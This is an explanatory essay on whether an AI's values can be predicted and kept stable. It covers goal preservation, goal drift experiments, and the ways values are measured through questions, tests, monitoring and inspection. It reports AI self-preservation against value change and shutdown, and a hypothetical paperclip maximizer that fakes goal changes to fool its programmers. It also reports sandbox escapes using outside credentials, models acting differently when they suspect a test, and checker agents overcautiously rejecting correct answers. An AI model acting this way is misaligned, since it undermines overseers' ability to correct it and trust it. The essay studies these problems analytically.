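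Byrnes thinks there are only two explanations for an AI's ability, imitation and consequentialism. In imitation, a model learns to predict what a skilled person would do and then does it. He thinks language models get nearly all their ability this way, and accepts that they aren't ruthless by default, because the people they imitate mostly aren't. Consequentialism here means pursuing certain results by searching for actions that bring them about. A system that does this will use any means that works unless something stops it. If its goal is to make a person happy, it may consider drugging them. If training punishes lies, it may learn only to avoid getting caught.

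Byrnes argues that imitation alone can't take an AI indefinitely far beyond what people already know. He thinks either language models will reach a limit and another kind of AI will overtake them, or developers will get them past that limit by making them much more consequentialist. He expects the resulting AI to be ruthless in either case. His argument depends on how much of language models' ability comes from imitation, and one commenter objected that reinforcement learning already makes up a growing share of their training.

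Carlsmith and Byrnes both think that present models owe some of their good behavior to human material, and both would be alarmed by a superintelligence that wanted certain outcomes and had nothing to restrain it. They disagree about whether a motive like "don't lie" can survive in an AI whose abilities come from pursuing results. Carlsmith thinks it might, at least while AIs have few easy ways to take over. Byrnes thinks that pursuing results will by default turn the motive into "don't get caught", and that nobody yet knows how to prevent this.

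Most people can make long plans without being ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts, which evolution gave us and developers don't know how to build. A commenter suggested that language models may already have picked up something similar by imitating us, and could keep it while learning to pursue results as humans do.

Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. To come out with new sciences and industries, as humanity did, they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. He argues that their errors would pile up unless they judged ideas by results, but that those results would gradually replace human text as the main influence on them. If the human influence shrank by 10% each century, about 0.5% of it would be left after 50 centuries.

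That influence wouldn't have to shrink if it helped determine what the models kept. Models that filtered out cruel ideas as well as useless ones would pass on part of what they inherited. People have replaced nearly everything their distant ancestors knew and still love their children, partly because each generation inherits that instinct through its genes. But a language model's kindness, if it has any, is stored in the same connections that further training changes, so learning new things could change it too.

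## Whether an AI's values would stay the same

Suppose researchers study an AI and conclude that it is humane. Their conclusion helps predict what the AI will do in ten years only if they measured its values correctly and those values last.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

A committed vegetarian would probably refuse a pill that would make them love steak and stop caring about cows. They might enjoy life more afterwards, but they judge the pill by the values they have now. The AI that wanted oak trees had the same reason to avoid a change that would make it want timber. Bostrom calls preserving one's current goals "goal-content integrity".

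This reasoning applies only to final goals. An AI that wants to grow oaks should switch from planting acorns to planting saplings as soon as it learns that more saplings survive. So an AI that drops a plan, even one it has followed for years, may still have the same final goal.

Today's models may already protect their values to some extent. The *Technical Report* on changing goals by Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) cites experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues in which language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being told to.

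### Four reasons to change a goal

Bostrom describes four factors that could lead an agent to change its own final goals on purpose. One is social signaling. For example, a company may turn down a good deal with an AI because it expects the AI to break the agreement. The AI could solve this by adopting a final goal of keeping its commitments and letting the company check that it has this goal.

An AI might also have a reason to change its goals because others may have preferences about them. A rich aunt might leave her money only to a nephew who truly loves opera. A nephew who could make himself love opera would have a reason to do it, even if he cared only about the money.

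An agent may also have preferences about its own goals. Some people want to be more compassionate than they are, and an AI with a final goal like that would change its other values if it could.

The remaining factor is the memory an AI needs to store its utility function. Suppose a paperclip maximizer's utility function includes a long clause about clips made of antimatter. The clause has a one-in-a-million chance of ever mattering and will be worth a million paperclips if it does, so on average it is worth one. If the AI could use the same memory to make ten more paperclips, it should delete the clause.

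An AI that deleted parts of its goal to save storage space would rarely behave very differently, because it would delete only the parts it didn't expect to need. Changing its goal for social signaling could change its behavior completely.

### The paperclip maximizer that stopped wanting only paperclips

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine a paperclip maximizer that reaches human-level intelligence and realizes that its programmers will probably switch it off. It considers promising to look after them. But once it was no longer at risk of being switched off, it would have no reason to keep the promise, and the programmers would probably realize this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what its programmers want.

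This can make sense even for an AI that cares only about paperclips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI would make 1,000 paperclips if it kept running with its old goal and 500 with the new one. There is a 10% chance that the programmers would let it run with the old goal and a 90% chance with the new one.

Keeping the old goal: 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 paperclips

Adopting the new goal: 0.9 × 500 = 450 paperclips

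The AI expects more paperclips if it stops caring only about paperclips.

Pretending to change might be better still. If a fake change had a 60% chance of fooling the programmers, the AI would expect 600 paperclips from it. If the chance was only 20%, the AI would expect 200 and would do better to really change. Miller and colleagues therefore say that an AI will usually change its utility function only if it expects the change to serve its old goal better, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goals.

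Later in the story, the AI also gives weight to the rest of humanity, and makes its code easier to read so that people will believe it. By the time it is powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. It searches itself for a virus that its earlier self might have hidden to restore the old goal.

The changes needn't make an AI nicer. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that visibly can't bear to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, though two such agents will get nothing. An AI may also do better if it remains able to lie. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows that the castle is strong will leave, one who knows that it is weak will destroy it, and one who can't tell will only raid the fields. An AI that can't lie will announce that a strong castle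 is strong, so its silence reveals a weak one. If the AI loses 100 when the castle is destroyed and 20 when the fields are raided, one that can't lie loses 50 on average, while a known liar loses 20.

A series of sensible changes can also end badly for the original goal. Suppose a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer become allies, and each adopts a utility function that gives half its weight to paperclips and half to thumbtacks. A third AI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its values. If war would leave 20 of each object, and surrender would leave 100 thumbtacks and no paperclips, their shared utility function gives

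war: 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 20

surrender: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50

so they surrender. The first AI now hates paperclips, although it agreed to both changes. It could have protected itself with a rule against any further change that its original goal would count as a loss. But its ally would then have had less reason to trust its new fondness for thumbtacks.

The case counts against the claim that orthogonality holds in every environment, which Miller and colleagues call the strong orthogonality thesis, because an AI clever enough to see the advantage of changing its goal would change it. In the most competitive environments, where a slight disadvantage is fatal, the surviving AIs might all end up with nearly the same utility function, which would serve mostly to influence the other AIs.

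The weak thesis, that nearly every combination is possible in some environment, still holds, because an AI far more powerful than everyone else doesn't need allies and can go on wanting only paperclips. Unfortunately, that AI's goals would also matter most to us. The argument may not apply to present models either, since even their developers can't read their goals reliably, and an AI gains little from changing its goals if nobody can see the change.

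### Changing through reflection

An AI might also come to want something different just by thinking, for example by reflecting on morality. Such a change would make a forecast of its values wrong, whether it improved them or made them worse.

Bostrom observes that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those goals are. For example, a lawyer who becomes a teacher may only have discovered what she had always wanted. But sometimes the goals themselves change. People who decide to have a child may not particularly like children, yet expect to love this one for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that they may already have a final goal of becoming someone who cares about another person in this way.

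People also revise goals that conflict, and an AI might do the same. For example, an AI that valued both honesty and sparing people's feelings would eventually face a conflict between them, such as when someone asked its opinion of a bad novel they had written. We could predict that it would have to settle the conflict, but we might not be able to predict how.

Reflecting during a conversation doesn't change a language model's connection strengths. A change of mind therefore normally lasts only as long as the model can read the text that records it, unless developers train the model on that text. But an agent that works for days accumulates a lot of text, which can cause it to stray from its goal.

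### Drifting away from a goal

Arike and colleagues designed the stock-trading test of goal drift that Menon and colleagues later repeated. In the original, the agent's assigned goal was either profit or low carbon emissions, and emails and news articles pushed it towards the other one. Arike and colleagues compared each run with one without this pressure. If an agent invested 80% of its budget in stocks that suited its goal without pressure, and 60% with it, its drift score was 0.2.

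The four models tested have all since been replaced. When the instructions simply stated the goal, the models' scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Drift fell significantly when the instructions told the model that this was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other goal.

Arike and colleagues also tested whether a means could turn into an end. They told agents whose goal was low emissions to pursue profit first, as a step towards that goal, and then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from the emissions goal after 16 rounds of seeking profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64. The agents were worse at selling the polluting stocks they already owned than at avoiding new ones.

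The agents seem to have been copying their own earlier behavior. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking rounds with one meaningless message of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main cause. Filling the record with gibberish replies from the agent made it fail more often. The evidence is only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

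Menon and colleagues made the switch back harder for newer models. In one test, GPT-4o-mini spent 32 steps cutting emissions as a temporary goal, then continued for ten steps after it should have returned to pursuing profit, and the newer models took over from there. Only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to a drift score of zero within ten steps. Most of the others recognized the right goal and invested new money to meet it, but didn't sell the stocks they had inherited.

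A model can get a low drift score by sticking to a harmful instruction. Menon and colleagues also told models to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in an emergency room queue, so putting the sickest first counted as drift. At each step, critical patients had a 20% chance of dying, and the models received messages urging them to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models largely kept putting insured patients first.

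We may learn more about an AI's values from the direction of its drift than from the amount. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents drifted away from instructions that opposed strongly held values, such as security and privacy, but resisted drifting away from instructions that supported those values. If the drift came only from confusion, we would expect it to be about equal in both directions.

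A group of agents can also drift because one of them gives too much weight to its own role. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that check other agents' answers and reject correct ones because they prioritize accepting only answers that are beyond doubt over finishing the task.

All these findings concern goals that models got from their instructions. Arike and colleagues point out that their results may not apply to goals acquired in training, which would be more worrying if they were bad. Those goals could be much more stable within one model but could still change whenever its developer trained a new version.

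### Four ways to measure an AI's values

Researchers can ask an AI what it values, give it choices in tests, watch it in ordinary use, or look inside it.

Asking an AI about its values takes little effort and can cover situations that nobody could set up as a test. The answers are sometimes accurate. When Arike and colleagues asked their agents which goal they had been following, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong one, while GPT-4o mini, which drifted most, named the wrong one in a large majority of runs. But these models had no obvious reason to lie, whereas an AI with a goal that its developers would remove does. Even an honest AI may not know what drives its behavior.

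Tests can reveal what an AI does as well as what it says. Researchers can fit utilities to its choices, or put it in situations that would be rare or dangerous in ordinary use. For example, Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep an AI away from other systems, and counted how often the models tested in it used credentials (such as passwords) or files from outside. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the results.

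| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The difference between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 is too small to mean much. In 1,000 scenarios each, Opus 5.5 would do this 33 times and Mythos 5.2 would do it 31 times. But Mythos 5 did this more than 12 times as often as Mythos 5.2, a later model in the same series. A forecast of Mythos 5.2's behavior based on Mythos 5 would have been far too pessimistic.

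The implications for the models' values are less clear. Getting out of the sandbox may have been Mythos 5's goal, or only a means of finishing its task. The lower rate for Mythos 5.2 could mean that it gives more weight to staying within limits, that it better understands where they are, or that it more often recognizes when someone is testing it.

### When the AI suspects a test

In 96% of cases in a separate UK government test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

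This weakens any inference from tests to ordinary use, because the model may behave differently when it thinks nobody is checking. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases but only 5% of ordinary ones, its rates of misbehavior are

in tests: 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 20% ≈ 1.8%

in ordinary use: 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 20% ≈ 19%

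The test would make the model look ten times safer than it was. Researchers could limit their analysis to cases where the model didn't suspect a test, but 1,000 tests would include only 40 of these. Even if the model misbehaved in none of them, its true rate of misbehavior in such cases could still be as high as 7%.

These numbers are invented, and a model that considers whether it is in a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. If it were just as suspicious in ordinary use, tests might predict its behavior quite well. Suspicion also seems unlikely to be the whole reason for Mythos 5.2's low rate in the sandbox test. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, yet Opus 5.5 did nearly as well. But subtracting the effect of suspicion from a test score requires knowing how the model behaves when it isn't suspicious.

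### Watching ordinary use and looking inside

Watching an AI in ordinary use largely avoids this problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports problem behaviors in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and these behaviors served the user's task rather than an independent goal of the model. This is reassuring about everyday work, although 0.01% of 10 million outputs is still 1,000.

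Ordinary use reveals little about values that matter only in unusual situations. If a model gets a real chance to seize power once in 10 million conversations, a million good conversations are almost no evidence of what it would do with that chance. Safeguards can also hide what a model would have done. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has stricter safeguards, and when these block a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older Claude model answers instead. Anyone who studied Fable's answers on these subjects would partly be studying the older model.

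Monitoring AI agents may also get harder. Developers typically use another AI to read an agent's actions and written reasoning. The AI Security Institute warns that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening.

Researchers can look inside a model without its cooperation. They have found features linked to misaligned behavior and changed that behavior by turning the features up or down. They could also turn down a model's suspicion that it is being tested and see whether it still behaved well. The main difficulty is interpreting what they find, since activity linked to power might reflect a goal of gaining power or only a student's request for help with an essay on *Macbeth*. A goal that rarely affects a model's behavior might also be inactive whenever researchers look.

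Developers have to combine all this evidence without an agreed way to weigh it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judges it very unlikely that its models have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown. It also acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that their tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls such assessments ultimately "a function of vibes" in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), though he tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment remains low for the newest model.

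Using several methods helps most if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of the four has a 30% chance of missing a bad goal. If their failures are independent, the chance that all four miss it is

0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8%

But if they all fail in the same cases, the chance is still 30%. An AI that hid its goal well could defeat both questions and tests, and it would look harmless in ordinary use until it had something to gain. Internal inspection is the method most likely to catch such an AI, so a forecast of its values would depend heavily on how well inspection works.
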